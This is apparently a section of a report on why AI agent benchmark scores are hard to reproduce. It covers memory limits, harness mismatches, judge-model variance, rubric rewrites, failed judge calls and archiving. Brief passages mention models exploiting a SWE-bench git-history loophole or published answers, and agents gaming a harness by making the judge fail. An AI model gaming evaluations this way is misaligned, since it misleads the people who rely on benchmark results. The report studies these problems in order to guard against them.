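Under the strict limit, a brief rise in memory use could shut down the container. Tripling the limit prevented many of these crashes, but most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models started by installing large data-science packages and, under tight limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the calculation themselves and needed far less memory. The limit therefore affected which skills the benchmark rewarded.

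SWE-bench scores were less sensitive, rising by 1.54 points with five times the memory. In both experiments, the changed limits applied to the agents' work as well as to grading, so the results don't isolate the effect on grading. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups match. It also saw scores vary with the time of day, possibly because the model's service was slower at busy times, but did not measure this.

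Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which produced fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. To deal with random variation, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends several independent runs per task, and the Laguna report averages four. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent difference between evaluators, such as one always allowing less memory.

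### Different set-ups and versions

The software around a model can affect its score more than the machine does. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench scores can differ by 20 points or more depending on the agent software.

Sometimes the cause is a mismatch in the setup. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* describes one on SWE-bench. The agent framework OpenHands worked on a copy of the project in one folder, but the tests used the copy in another, so even a perfect fix would have failed.

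Evaluators may also use different set-ups without knowing it. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which set-up to use, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

Benchmarks change too. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the developers of that version revised 20 of the previous 74 tasks and removed eight that had become too easy. If a model had solved 40 of the 74 tasks, including the eight removed, its score would fall from 54% to 48% (32 of 66), even if the revisions made no difference.

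### Why a judge's verdicts vary

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the model is meant to choose the most probable token every time.

Setting the temperature to zero still doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the service is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change the choice, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between runs at temperature zero, though these were for agents' scores, not judges' verdicts.

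*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) studied a task closer to judging, in which models read the code of software tests and decided which were flaky. When the models repeated the task, between 0% and 25% of their answers changed, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

Changing the prompt can also change a judge model's verdicts. Peng and colleagues found that a stricter prompt helped one judge and harmed another. If evaluators use the judge through a company's service, the company may update or withdraw the model. Recording the exact version helps only while the company still offers it. Evaluators can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose files are public, but its output may still vary with the hardware and software that run it.

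### Repeating the judgment and rewriting the rubric

Gerek and colleagues measured how much their scores changed when they repeated the judgment and, separately, when they rewrote the rubric. They used four patches for each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, three from coding agents and one from the project's maintainers.

GPT-5.4 first marked all 400 patches five times with the same rubrics. The correlation between two rounds of scores averaged 0.985. The standard deviation of a patch's five scores averaged 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 275 patches got the same score every time. Its verdict on a criterion differed between rounds in 4.8% of cases. Scores near the middle of the scale varied more than high ones.

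These results came from the judge with its reasoning setting turned off. Medium reasoning effort raised the share of criteria with changing verdicts to 6.9% and moved the average score of 107 patches by more than 0.10. Gerek and colleagues didn't test which setting was more accurate, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote three separate rubrics for each task, using the same instructions.

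| | Same rubric, five judgments | Three different rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Tasks where all four patches kept the same order | 63 of 100 in every round | 33 to 37 of 100 between any two rubrics |

Rewriting the rubric caused about four times as much variation in the score as repeating the judgment. Each new rubric had different criteria, so it measured a slightly different set of requirements.

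Under the invented rubric for matplotlib-24362, the faulty patch met criteria worth 7 of 10 points and scored 0.7. It would have scored 1.0 if the rubric had left out the one criterion the patch failed, and 0.5 if the rubric had included only the two must-have criteria. A patch that scores 0.8 on one rubric is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.7 on another.

Some of the variation cancels out over many tasks. The mean AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate passing patches from failing ones, was between 0.818 and 0.842 for all three sets of rubrics.

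### When a verdict is missing

A judge may also fail to return a verdict, perhaps because its service is down. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build complete business web applications, includes a rule for this. Fixed rules check most features, and a model judge grades things like page layout.

If a call to the judge fails, the harness removes that check's points from both the agent's total and the maximum. But if an earlier failure prevents a check from running, for instance because the application never started, the check scores zero and its points stay in the maximum.

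Suppose fixed checks are worth 80 points and the judge's checks are worth 20. An agent earns 40 points on the fixed checks, and the judge would give it 5.

| What happens | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works | (40 + 5) / 100 | 45% |
| The judge fails, and the harness removes its points | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| The judge fails, and the harness counts zero | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Removing the points avoids penalising the agent for an outage, but here it raises the score. If the judge would have given 15 points, the outage would instead lower the score from 55% to 50%. The score stays the same only if the agent would have earned the same share of the missing points as of the rest.

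Ren and colleagues record how many points the harness removed. They also report a score that excludes all of the judge's checks. In this example, that score is 50% whether the judge works or fails.

The rule is riskier if a submission can make the judge fail. Gerek and colleagues left eight patches unscored because they were too long for the judge, mostly due to automatically generated files. If a benchmark removed the points in such cases, an agent could avoid a bad mark by submitting too much text.

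### Fixed answers, publication and secrecy

A fixed-answer check has none of these problems. It compares the contents of a file, such as 142,400, with the stored answer, and the result will be the same on any machine, even in ten years, although a pass means much less once the answer is public.

Outsiders need the tests, answers or rubrics to find mistakes like those OpenAI's audits found, but models can exploit the same material. CAISI suggests that evaluators publish the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. If they can't publish any transcripts, they can still describe their settings and how they looked for cheating. Public logs for SWE-bench allowed outsiders to work out how much the git history loophole had affected the leaderboard.

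An evaluator can also publish the grading code and withhold the expected answers. To prove later that the answers haven't changed, the evaluator can publish a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from them. When the evaluator retires the benchmark and releases the answers, anyone can check that they match the hash. If an answer is a short number such as 142,400, an attacker could find it by hashing every six-digit number until one matched. Adding a long random string to the answer before calculating the hash prevents this. Until the evaluator releases the answers, outsiders can't check whether they are correct.

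### What to archive

Small omissions can make a result impossible to repeat. Gerek and colleagues published a script that downloads the patches they graded and checks their hashes. But they didn't record which model wrote the rubrics for an early experiment on rubric length, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly. Ding and colleagues could not reconstruct one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rules because the recorded history conflicted with the released code.

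*Position* recommends that leaderboards require a record of the model, the agent software version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. Each grading method needs further records.

| Method | Needed to repeat the grading | Needed to check the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | The submission, grading code and benchmark version | The agent's transcript and settings |
| Tests | The container image, packages, test files, network rules and resource limits | The full log of every run, including crashes and repeats |
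| Returned values, as in SplitBench | The values, expected answers and comparison rules | The record of which input produced each value |
| Fixed answers and result files | The stored answers and matching or scoring rules | The source of each answer, or a hash while it is secret |
| Machine-checked proofs | The theorem, definitions, libraries and exact version of the checker | The checker's output and any assumptions it accepted |
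| Model judge | The exact model version, full prompt and settings, and the model's files if available | Every reply, including failed calls |
| Rubric | The criteria and weights, and everything listed for the judge | The verdict on each criterion, and the model and prompt that wrote the rubric |

If a company withdraws the judge model, outsiders can still use the saved replies to inspect each verdict and recalculate the score. They can't grade new submissions with that judge, so to compare a later system with earlier ones, they would have to grade the archived submissions again with a new judge.
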